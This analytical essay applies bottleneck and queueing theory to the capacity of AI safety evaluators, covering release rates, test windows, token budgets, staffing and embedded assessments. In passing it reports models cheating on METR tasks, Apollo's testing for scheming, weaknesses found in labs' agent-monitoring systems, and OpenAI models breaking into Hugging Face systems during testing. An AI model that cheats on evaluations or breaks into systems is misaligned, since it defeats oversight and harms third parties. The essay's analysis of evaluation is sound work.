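Another of Goldratt's measures would make matters worse. He suggested multiplying the value of a late order by the number of days it is late and charging the result to the department where the order is stuck. Murphy says that each department then tries to get rid of late work like a "hot potato". To prevent sloppy work, quality control sends bad parts back to the department that made them, along with the charge. In AI testing, the late work is often stuck in quality control itself. Testers who held a $60m release for ten extra days would be charged 600 million "dollar-days"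 and get no credit for any danger they found.

A simple amendment is to subtract the harm that the developer should expect from faults its tests miss:

adjusted T = T − (*p* × *m* × *L*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model has a serious fault, *m* is the chance that the tests miss it, and *L* is the harm in dollars if the company releases the model with the fault. If there are several kinds of fault, managers add up the expected harm from each. All the figures in the table below are again invented, and *L* is $1 billion for every release. The example assumes that engineers can cheaply repair any fault that testers find.

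| Release | *p* | *m* | Expected harm | Adjusted T | Adjusted T per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 25% | $5m | $95m | $95,000 |
| B | 10% | 30% | $30m | $30m | $75,000 |
| C | 5% | 20% | $10m | $45m | $90,000 |

The order was B, C, A and is now A, C, B. Testing and releasing A is worth $95m, compared with $75m for B and C together.

The amended measure also puts a value on testing a model more thoroughly. B and C leave 100 of the 1,000 hours unused. Those hours are worthless by the original measure because no other release fits into them. But if spending them on B cut the chance of missing a fault from 30% to 5%, the expected harm would fall by $25m, or $250,000 per hour. B and C would then be worth $100m together, slightly more than A.

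Nobody knows *L* precisely, and *p* is often a guess too. Managers can partly get around this by calculating how large the harm would have to be to cancel the gain. For B, with its original 400 hours of tests, that break-even harm is $60m ÷ 0.03 = $2 billion. For C it is $5.5 billion and for A $20 billion. It's easier to judge whether a fault could plausibly do more than $2 billion of damage than to put an exact price on it. The developer could also set a maximum acceptable risk and rank only the releases below it, using ordinary T. It would then avoid pricing harm in dollars, but testers would get no credit for making an acceptable model safer.

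The amended measure is still incomplete, because T also leaves out benefits that nobody pays the developer for. If a company uses a model to find and repair security holes in widely used software, millions of people who never paid for the model are safer. Counting those benefits would sometimes strengthen the case for release enough to outweigh an unfavourable adjusted T.

### Who bears the harm

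A missed fault often harms people who are not the developer's customers. If hackers use a model to steal a hospital's records, the patients are harmed even though they had no part in the model's sale. Economists call this an external cost. The developer bears some of it through lawsuits, lost business and stricter regulation, but probably not all.

If the developer subtracts only the 10% of the harm it expects to bear, A is worth $99.5m to it, while B and C together are worth $111m. It therefore chooses B and C again, although the expected harm to the world hasn't changed. A becomes the more profitable choice only if the developer expects to bear more than about 43% of the harm.

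The share is probably low for several reasons. Victims may be unable to prove which model a criminal used, or whether it made any difference. They can't collect more than the company owns, which matters most for the largest disasters. Managers may also tell themselves that a rival's model would have done the same damage, and the harm may come years after the revenue. Watson and colleagues report a similar complaint about throughput accounting in general, that tying managers' pay to cash flow leads them to neglect the long term.

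The developer's share of the losses may also vary from one fault to another. An embarrassing but harmless answer that spreads on social media could hurt the company more than anyone else, while a rare fault that helps someone make a weapon could harm strangers far more than the company. A developer that counts only its own losses would have its testers spend too much time on the first kind of fault and too little on the second.

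Goldratt's method doesn't specify whose losses to count. In Murphy's summary, the owners alone decide a company's goal, but Blackstone mentions that people have applied the theory to non-profit organisations such as schools. A government evaluator could therefore use the same method and count all the harm. It would put A first and B last, while a developer that counted a tenth of the harm would put B first and A last, even if they agreed on every fact about the models.

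## Queueing results on busy stations

Goldratt wanted the bottleneck to be busy all the time and working on the right jobs, but his rules don't show how long each job will wait for it. That can be calculated with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues* (Li and Goldberg, 2017) traces the theory to engineers such as Erlang, who pioneered it in the early 20th century while designing telecommunication networks. Queueing theory shows that an evaluation team with enough capacity for a whole year's models can still make most of them wait, some for months.

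### Little's law

The simplest result is Little's law:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of items in a system, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per unit of time, and W is the average time each item spends there. John Little proved it in 1961. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little (2011) explains that the law holds because an item standing in a queue is also waiting.

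Suppose an evaluator's staff count the models under evaluation on each of 240 working days, and the daily counts add up to 600. The average count is 600 ÷ 240 = 2.5 models. If 12 models arrived and left during the year, each stayed an average of 600 ÷ 12 = 50 days. Models arrived at a rate of 12 ÷ 240 = 0.05 a day, and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The average count must equal the arrival rate times the average stay because both averages are calculated from the same 600 model-days.

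Little's law holds exactly for the period the staff measured, however unevenly the models arrived and in whatever order the staff took them, but Little points out that it describes the past and doesn't forecast anything. It is mainly useful for finding a missing figure or exposing a wrong one. Bill Lovejoy, who studies hospitals, told Little that hospital data are often inconsistent and that the law is a good check on them. If a developer tests 12 models a year and says that each spends 50 days in testing, it should have an average of about 1.6 models in testing at a time. If it never has more than one, at least one of those figures is wrong.

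### How waits grow with utilisation

Utilisation, written ρ (rho), is the share of a station's capacity that is in use. For a single station it equals λτ, where λ (lambda) is the arrival rate and τ (tau) is the average time an item takes once work on it starts. If an evaluation takes ten days and a new model arrives every 12.5 days on average, utilisation is 10 ÷ 12.5 = 80%. If utilisation stays above 100%, the backlog grows without limit.

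In the early 1960s the mathematician John Kingman worked out how waits behave as utilisation approaches 100%. The usual approximation for one station that takes items in order of arrival is:

Wq ≈ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [(ca² + cs²)/2] × τ

Wq is the mean wait before work on an item starts. The symbol ca is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its mean, so it is 0 if items arrive at equal intervals and 1 if they arrive completely at random. The symbol cs is the same ratio for service times. Lecture slides from Eindhoven University of Technology describe the formula as the product of variability, utilisation and time.

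For a ten-day evaluation with ca² and cs² both equal to 1, the formula gives these results. The last column comes from applying Little's law to the queue alone.

| Utilisation | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Mean wait | Models waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 days | 0.5 |
| 80% | 4 | 40 days | 3.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 days | 8.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 190 days | 18 |

An evaluator who goes from being busy 80% of the time to 95% handles 19% more models, but each model waits almost five times as long. The wait grows this much because an evaluator can only clear a backlog in spare time. If a test overruns by ten days, an evaluator with 20% of their time spare needs about 50 days to catch up, and one with 5% spare needs about 200.

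According to Technion's lecture notes *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, the approximation is exact when items arrive completely at random, and it becomes more accurate for other arrival patterns as utilisation rises. Kingman also proved an upper limit on the mean wait, which Li and Goldberg state. In this example the limit is 51, 101 and 200 days at 80%, 90% and 95% utilisation, so the true mean wait can't be much longer than the approximation.

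Individual waits vary a lot around the mean. Another of Kingman's results implies that at 90% utilisation, about one model in ten would not wait at all and about one in eight would wait more than 200 days. These figures are long-run averages. An evaluator who opens with no backlog could take years to reach a mean wait of 190 days, and by then the models and the tests would have changed, so the table is better evidence of how steeply waits rise than of how long any particular model will wait.

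Little describes a rule of thumb from Mark Harris, a doctor who designs staffing systems for emergency departments. If ten patients arrive an hour and a doctor can treat 2.5, the department needs at least four doctors, and Harris would add 10% to 20% to that minimum. The resulting utilisation of 83% to 91% would be high for an evaluator, because waits grow in proportion to service time. A wait of nine service times is under four hours when a doctor spends 24 minutes on each patient, but three months when an evaluation takes ten days. The hospital also has several doctors sharing the same patients, which shortens waits further.

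### Irregular release dates

If developers release models at irregular intervals, ca² rises. When the standard deviation of those intervals is twice their mean, ca² is 4 and the middle term of the formula is (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The mean waits of 40, 90 and 190 days then become 100, 225 and 475 days.

A small example shows how this happens. By a recursion that Lindley published in 1952, a model's wait is the previous model's wait plus the length of the previous test, minus the time between the two arrivals, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose six models arrive on the same day, every 120 days, and each test takes exactly ten days. The models wait 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, or 25 on average, although the evaluator is idle half the time. If the same six models arrived 20 days apart, none would wait.

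Low average demand therefore doesn't guarantee short waits. *Bounds on Performance*, a textbook chapter on computer systems, notes that at any average arrival rate, however low, waits will exceed any proposed limit if enough jobs arrive at once. If AI companies rush to answer each other's launches, their evaluators will get work in batches like this. The companies could shorten the waits without hiring anyone by spreading out their launch dates, but each would want the others to move.

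### A line with four stations

Most models pass through several stations. Denning and Buzen (1978), in *The Operational Analysis of Queueing Network Models*, analysed computers in which each job visits devices such as a processor and a disk. They multiplied the number of visits a job makes to a device by the time per visit. The product is the job's service demand, D, at that device. No device can be busy more than 100% of the time, so in the long run:

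throughput ≤ 1/Dmax

where Dmax is the largest service demand at any station. Lead time, meanwhile, can't be shorter than the sum of all the demands if each job visits one station after another.

Here is an illustrative line for AI models, with invented numbers and one model at a time at each station:

| Station | Days per model | Share of time busy at full output |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | 20 | 80% |
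| Internal tests | 15 | 60% |
| Outside tests | 10 | 40% |
| Safeguards | 25 | 100% |

A model needs at least 20 + 15 + 10 + 25 = 70 days to get through the line, which can finish at most one model every 25 days. If the developer halves the time for internal tests, the minimum lead time falls by 7.5 days to 62.5. The developer can then release each model sooner, but still at most one every 25 days, because the safeguards take as long as before.

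If the developer instead halves the time for safeguards, lead time falls to 57.5 days and a model can come out every 20 days. Output rises by 25% rather than doubling, because further training is now the slowest station.

Repeat visits can also move the bottleneck. If late changes to each model force the staff to run every internal test twice, the demand on internal testing rises to 2 × 15 = 30 days, and it becomes the bottleneck even though nobody is working more slowly. A manager who looked only at the length of one round of tests would miss the shift.

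Confusing lead time with throughput can lead a company to buy the wrong machine. *Bounds on Performance* describes an insurance company that needed interim replacements for the computers at twenty sites and believed one candidate would perform 1.5 to 2 times as well as the old machines. The candidate's disk needed 1.9 seconds per request instead of 4.0, but its processor needed 5.1 seconds instead of 4.6. A single request would finish in 7.0 seconds instead of 8.6. However, the processor was the bottleneck, so with about fifteen or more users the new machine would have been slower than the old one. After analysts did this arithmetic and confirmed it with tests, the company chose a different model.

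Speeding up one kind of work can also slow other work that shares a station with it. In one of Denning and Buzen's examples, a computer runs long jobs in the background while people at terminals make short requests. A processor five times as fast would let it run 4.5 long jobs a second instead of fewer than one. Those jobs would crowd the disk, and people at the terminals would wait at least 7.8 seconds instead of four. An AI developer that speeds up the training of many small models could similarly crowd out the testing of a large one.

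### Large releases as projects

The limit of one model every 25 days matters only if enough models are in progress to keep the slowest station busy. Denning and Buzen calculate that number by dividing the total service demand by the largest demand at any one station, which here gives 70 ÷ 25 = 2.8 models. With fewer in progress, even the slowest station must sometimes stand idle, and lead time limits throughput instead. A developer that works on only one model at a time finishes one every 70 days, and halving the internal tests does raise its output, by 12%.

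A developer that makes six releases in a 240-day working year, at 70 days each, has an average of 6/240 × 70 = 1.75 models in progress by Little's law. Its safeguards team is busy for 150 of the 240 days. Every station has time to spare, so none is a bottleneck in Jonah's sense, but every release still takes at least 70 days. A few large releases a year are more like building projects than widgets on a production line, so the time each takes depends on its critical path, the longest chain of dependent tasks.

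Suppose engineers build the safeguards while colleagues run the internal tests, and outside testers need the finished safeguards so that they can attack them. The release then takes 20 + 25 + 10 = 55 days. The internal tests take only 15 days and finish ten days before anybody needs the results, so halving them saves no time. Halving the outside tests saves five days. That station has the least work of the four, so managers looking for the busiest team would not start there.

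Goldratt applied his ideas to projects in another novel, *Critical Chain* (1997). A critical path is based only on which tasks depend on which, while Goldratt's critical chain also accounts for tasks that need the same people. If the engineers who build the safeguards also have to run the internal tests, they can't do both at once, and the release takes 70 days again. Rearranging the plan won't fix that. The developer needs more people who can do either job.

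The book also moves the safety margin from individual tasks to the end of the project. Goldratt thought that people pad their estimates and then waste the padding by starting late or juggling several jobs, so he would replace it with a single, smaller buffer. The buffer can be smaller because independent delays partly offset each other. If four tasks in a row each have a standard deviation of five days and their delays are independent, the whole chain has a standard deviation of √(4 × 5²) = 10 days. A margin of two standard deviations adds 40 days if it is applied to each task, but only 20 if it is applied to the whole chain.

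Delays in AI projects may not be independent, since an unusually capable model could need more time at every stage. Managers may also be tempted to promise customers a date that ignores the buffer. They would then have to make up any delay by shortening the last stage, which in this plan is outside testing.

When releases overlap, several projects may need the same biologists in the same week. Goldratt's followers then stagger the projects around the scarcest people, who set the pace as the drum does in his factories. The critical path can therefore matter when a company has one release in hand, and the bottleneck when the same company has several.

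### Bottlenecks that move

The examples so far have used fixed numbers, which makes the bottleneck easy to find. In practice, managers usually look for the station with the highest utilisation or the longest queue. Either measure can mislead them, because two stations may be almost equally busy and a queue can't grow past the space available for it.

*A Practical Bottleneck Detection Method* (Roser, Nakano and Tanaka, 2001) instead identifies the bottleneck as the machine with the longest average uninterrupted active period, since the other machines interrupt it least. A machine is active when it is working, under repair or changing tools, because other machines may have to wait for it. It is inactive when it is waiting for parts or has nowhere to put finished ones.

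The researchers, who worked at a Toyota laboratory, tried this on a simulated line of eight machines. Two machines were active 97% and 99% of the time, too close to identify the bottleneck with confidence. But the second machine's average active period was almost 90 times as long as the first's. A longer simulation confirmed that the second machine was the bottleneck.

In *Shifting Bottleneck Detection* (2002), Roser, Nakano and Tanaka extended the method to single moments. At any moment, the bottleneck is the machine whose current active period is longest. When that period overlaps with the next bottleneck's, the bottleneck is shifting from one machine to the other. They simulated a line of four machines, of which the third was busy 88% of the time and the others 80%. The busiest machine was the only bottleneck about a third of the time, or 62% counting the periods when the bottleneck was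 shifting to or from it. By the same count, the first machine's total was 33% and the second and fourth machines' totals were 23% each, although all three were equally busy. Roser and colleagues suspect that a machine near the start matters more because it can starve more of the machines after it.

So even in a steady simulated factory, the busiest station played no part in the bottleneck more than a third of the time. Bottlenecks also move for lasting reasons, such as seasonal demand or a new product, as Roser, Nakano and Tanaka (2003) note in *Comparison of Bottleneck Detection Methods for AGV Systems*. AI developers often introduce new products, and a model that is much better at hacking than the previous release could move a company's bottleneck from its biologists to its security testers.

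Factories that make varied goods to order are probably a closer match for AI evaluation. Thürer, Ma and colleagues (2021) simulated such factories in *Bottleneck Detection in High-variety Make-to-Order Shops with Complex Routings* and found that utilisation identified momentary bottlenecks best. But the bottleneck it identified changed so often that they consider active periods the better overall choice in practice.

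An AI company could try the method with a log of when each team was working and when it was waiting. If testers worked for 60 days without a break while the filter engineers kept stopping to wait for test results, that would suggest the testers were the bottleneck. Unlike idle machines, testers with no model to test will usually write new tests or tidy up old reports. The log would need to record this time as waiting, or the testers would appear to have one long active period. Six releases a year also provide very little data compared with the roughly 6,000 parts in the eight-machine simulation.

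### Sharing evaluators

Evaluators can cut waiting without working faster if they share a queue. Suppose two developers each have one evaluator who is busy 90% of the time, with the ten-day tests and random variation from before. Models wait 90 days on average at each company. If both evaluators take models from a single list, they are still busy 90% of the time, but the mean wait falls to about 43 days, according to Technion's version of the formula for several servers. With five developers and five evaluators, each also busy 90% of the time, it is about 15 days.

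With separate queues, one evaluator can be idle while models wait for the other, which a shared queue prevents. Li and Goldberg explain that when utilisation is close to 100%, several servers with one queue behave much like a single server that works several times as fast. Their paper also contains the first proof of a simple limit on waits for several servers, like Kingman's for one, which took more than fifty years to prove.

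The two developers could instead use the benefit for extra testing. If they accepted the original 90-day wait, their shared evaluators could run at almost 95% utilisation.

A third-party evaluator that serves several developers is already a kind of pool, but the one-off contracts that Brundage and colleagues describe are far from a shared queue. Each developer also has its own systems and secrets, so an evaluator may need weeks of preparation before switching companies, which would lengthen the service time and could cancel the gain from pooling. Pooling does little when every developer releases at the same time, because no evaluator is idle. It could also make mistakes more harmful, since a gap in the shared team's methods would affect every company's models.

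### Assumptions that evaluation breaks

Kingman's formula allows random arrivals, but it assumes that their pattern doesn't change over time and that each gap between arrivals is independent of the last. AI releases come in bursts, and a developer can choose when to send a model for testing. Little's law and Lindley's recursion still hold under these conditions, so when there are only a few models a year, a list of actual dates is more useful than an average rate.

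The formulas also assume that the length of a test doesn't depend on how many models are waiting. *Bounds on Performance* names this as the only assumption behind its limits. Even computers violate it. Little reports a load test in which a server's response time rose sharply once it was receiving about 18 requests a second. He attributes this to the work of keeping track of a long queue, which slows the server down and makes the queue even longer. Evaluators could have the same problem if they had to keep rearranging their schedules. Deadline pressure has the opposite effect, because people can finish sooner by testing less.

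The third assumption is that nobody leaves the queue. Technion's notes mention a different model for call centres, where impatient callers hang up. Developers can also leave, by releasing a model without the test. If an outside evaluator can test 24 models a year and developers want 36 tested, the backlog grows by 12 models a year when nobody leaves. But if each developer waits at most 14 days for testing to start and then launches anyway, no model waits longer than that, and at least 12 a year are released untested. Someone who looked only at waiting times would conclude that the evaluator was keeping up.

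## How much testing is asked for and how much can be done

Waiting times can hide a shortage of evaluators, so a better check is to compare the work new models create with the work evaluators can do. The public figures are incomplete, and most concern outside evaluators, although developers' own teams do much of the testing.

### How often new models arrive

Apollo Research is a third-party evaluator that tests whether models scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* lists the date of each launch for which it tested a model. The list includes five OpenAI launches in 2025 and four between January and 9 July 2026, a rate of almost eight a year. These are minimum figures because Apollo may not test every model, and part of the increase could come from Apollo testing a larger share.

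Anthropic released models even more often from June 2026. According to the dates on its system cards and METR's summaries, it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The average gap between releases was 38 days, and the shortest was 21.

The amount of testing work varies from launch to launch. Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, testers can measure its abilities once, but they have two sets of protections to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. METR and Apollo published results for Sol, the most capable.

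By a rough estimate, one outside team that spent 20 business days on every Anthropic and OpenAI launch would have more work than it could handle. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as the appropriate minimum for most evaluations, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Anthropic's launches came about every 27 business days, so they would take up 73% of the team's time. OpenAI's came about every 34 business days in early 2026 and would take up another 59%, for a total of 132%.

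With two teams, utilisation would fall to 66%. The calculation still leaves out Google, Meta and other developers, and each specialty, such as biology or hacking, would need its own teams. But it suggests that thorough outside testing of the leading models would take a few more teams in each specialty, not hundreds.

### What each launch requires

Evaluators also run more tests on each model than they used to. Apollo ran six evaluations on GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and 26 on GPT-5 that August. The developers' own programmes are much larger. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 covers weapons, hacking, AI research, child safety, elections, covert influence campaigns and hidden instructions in the material a model reads. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company broadened its alignment tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

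Individual tests have also grown longer, as measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 170 tasks in November 2025, it allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far. That figure is somewhat inflated because OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's software relied on, so each action used more tokens. METR also found that going beyond five million tokens made only a modest difference.

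Newer models seem to need more testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Optimal stopping* that some evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens. It had previously found that tests with a fixed token budget can systematically underestimate what models, especially recent ones, can do as agents. A model that needs 100 million tokens to break into a simulated network will fail if the evaluator stops it at ten million, and the evaluator may then conclude that the model can't do it. Cutting a test short therefore makes the result less precise and can make a dangerous model look safe.

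Some tests are expensive to create. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular hacking test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished security flaws. Canal said doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each would lose its value as a test once it became public.

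Figures for the total cost of an evaluation are rare. In *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post critical of METR, Ottenheimer (2026) puts the computing cost of one METR investigation at about $400,000, which OpenAI donated as credits. The investigation was of an incident, so the figure is only a rough guide to the cost of a pre-release test.

### Tests that stop working

Evaluators can also run out of tests that are hard enough. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR could not do so, because the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved. METR said it would need to build more hard tasks to establish a limit from testing alone.

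Cheating causes a different problem. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human would need. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was 2 hours 42 minutes, or 3 hours 50 minutes if METR counted cheating as success. Seven months later, METR (2026) got three very different answers for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
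|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours |
| METR discards the attempt | 71 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

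Doubling METR's time with Sol might have produced more of the same ambiguous results. METR lacked tasks that were harder to solve and harder to cheat on, which evaluators can write between launches without access to the new model. Evaluation capacity includes this work, which a longer evaluation window doesn't necessarily provide.

### How long evaluators get

In April 2025, METR said it had had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI rejected suggestions that it was compromising on safety. METR had more time with GPT-5 that summer, when it got access four weeks before the launch, according to a copy of its report that Longterm Wiki lists as *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

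Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues, who elsewhere give the time as "only 1 week". They also give a week for Claude Sonnet 4. They say evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to an unfamiliar model, or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons.

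A year later, METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and ten with Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Each period was twice as long as Apollo and AISI had with Sonnet 4.5, but half of the EU code's 20 days. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that their time had shrunk from weeks to days. The few published testing periods don't show a steady decline, but they come from different evaluators and companies, so they don't refute the testers' claim.

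Testing earlier can relieve the time pressure. METR (2026) dated its observations on Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the launch, so those tests can't have delayed it. But METR tested an early snapshot, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change significantly even in the last 20 business days before release. Evaluators may therefore have to choose between having more time and testing a version closer to the one customers will use.

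### What evaluators can reach

How much evaluators can test in a given number of days depends on their access to the model. According to Axios, developers often give outside testers a single connection with a usage cap, and several groups have to share it. Suppose the cap is a million tokens a minute and four groups share it equally (these numbers are invented). METR's budget for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, or 5.4 billion for one attempt at each of 170 tasks. At a quarter of a million tokens a minute, one group would need 15 days running around the clock, slightly longer than ten business days (two weeks). If each attempt stopped at five million tokens, the group would need less than two and a half days.

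Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal information and limited retraining. White-box access exposes all of the model's internal workings.

Deeper access to a model can save evaluators a lot of work. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries, an evaluator with black-box access needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities for each possible next word can sometimes calculate the risk directly, at least when the dangerous answer is short. The same staff could then test more in the same time. But someone with this access could also learn trade secrets or find ways around the safeguards.

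OpenAI has given evaluators more than basic access in several cases. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said outside assessors of o3 received early versions as well as the final candidates. METR could see GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and test a version without the usual protections. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company grants deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The company also offers to pay assessors, though some decline, and reviews their publications for accuracy and confidentiality before approving them.

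Outsiders can't repeat some tests even with good access. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous a criminal could make it. It asked outside experts to review its methods rather than repeat the tests, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and skills. The reviewers' advice changed the final experiment, but OpenAI still produced all the evidence.

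### Staff, money and the developers' own teams

METR is short of people more than money. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. That month, Business Insider reported that METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to a retelling on the Chinese finance site 金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said she would like a team many times larger and could raise the money, but couldn't find enough qualified people. If METR had no other costs, the new commitments would pay all 35 staff the top advertised salary for about four years.

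Those 35 people don't spend all their time on launches. Between June and November 2026, METR published five summaries of pre-release tests. During the year it also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, tested how well companies monitor their own AI agents, and investigated an incident at OpenAI. METR could put a bigger share of its staff on launches, but it would have to drop some of this other work, which may be worth more.

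Hiring is harder because evaluators need independence as well as skill. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. Many people who know how to test advanced models presumably work for the companies that build them, and some would have to give up valuable shares to qualify.

Much less is public about the developers' own capacity. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks for Mythos 5.1, and its automated behavioural audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios. This is testing on a large scale, but the figures don't show how many people the work occupied, how long it took or whether a finished model had to wait for it. Outsiders therefore can't use them to calculate the utilisation of Anthropic's testers or identify its bottleneck.

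Developers also need staff to set up secure access for outside evaluators, answer their questions and supervise their work. Charnock and colleagues warn that the employees who know how to do this may be too busy. Evaluators could then be unable to start even when they have time.

The table brings together the main figures on both sides.

| Measure | Figure | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI launches that Apollo tested | 5 in 2025; 4 in 2026 up to 9 July | Launches that Apollo didn't test |
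| Anthropic launches, 9 June to 9 November 2026 | 5 | Total testing time for each |
| METR's access to GPT-5 (2025) | From four weeks before launch | Staff hours used |
| Apollo's and AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | A week or less | Who chose the length |
| METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Length not stated | Length of the window |
| METR's access to Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 (2026) | Ten business days each | Who chose the length |
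| METR's budget for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Up to 32 million tokens per attempt, 170 tasks | Tokens actually used |
| AISI's figure for some recent evaluations | Hundreds of millions of tokens | Cost in money |
| METR's staff, August 2026 | 35 | Share working on pre-release tests |
| METR's new funding, six months to August 2026 | About $71 million in commitments | Share for pre-release tests |
| Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks | Staff, hours and computing power |

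### Too few evaluators or too little access

Barnes's account suggests that outside testing falls short because there aren't enough experts. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames developers' control over access. He told Axios that companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He considers short windows, limited connections and even expensive benchmarks "downstream of this problem".

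The two explanations have different remedies. Suppose an evaluator has four people and a ten-day window, or 40 person-days, and a thorough test takes 80. Doubling either the staff or the window would be enough. But if the four people already spend half their time waiting for a slow shared connection, four more would only wait too. The shadow price of staff would then be zero, while a longer window or a faster connection would still help.

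The published windows fit Chan's explanation somewhat better. Two separate organisations, Apollo and AISI, both had under a week with Sonnet 4.5, and METR had exactly ten business days with each of two successive Anthropic models. The windows would probably vary more if the evaluators' workloads determined them. This is weak evidence, because an evaluator might agree to a standard period that suits its own schedule.

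METR's inspections of monitoring systems also suggest that one or two people can achieve a lot in a few weeks if a company gives them access. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI, with similar success.

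But better access alone wouldn't have given METR the harder tasks it needed for Mythos 5, and it wouldn't let 35 people test every model from every company. Most plausibly, developers' decisions usually limit how much an evaluator can do on a particular launch, while the shortage of experts limits how many launches evaluators can cover and how quickly they can write new tests. A limit set by a developer's decision is a policy constraint in Pretorius's sense, and the developer can remove it without anyone hiring more staff.

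### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same on 12 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to six METR staff and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

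Embedded evaluators can examine models long before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before its release. Testing that late can't help with incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's own safety testing. Outsiders who see only the finished model also can't check how well the company supervises models that its staff already use.

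This arrangement also makes the workload steadier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had already assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, in an exercise designed to repeat periodically rather than follow launches. By Kingman's formula, jobs that arrive at even intervals wait about half as long on average as jobs that arrive at random, if job lengths vary randomly. Evaluators who already know a company's systems should also need less preparation for each new model.

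Embedded evaluators learn more about each company, but a small organisation can't spare enough people to embed them in many companies at once. Six staff are about a sixth of the 35 METR had in August. If METR placed teams of that size in four companies, it would have 11 people left for writing new tests and everything else.

OpenAI's version is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily, but agreed that the programme fell short of Altman's promise.

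Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one of these pilots. The nonprofit's staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to study OpenAI's alignment tests. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's safety committee will get the full findings.

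Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This should be better evidence for or against Chan's explanation than the length of a window.

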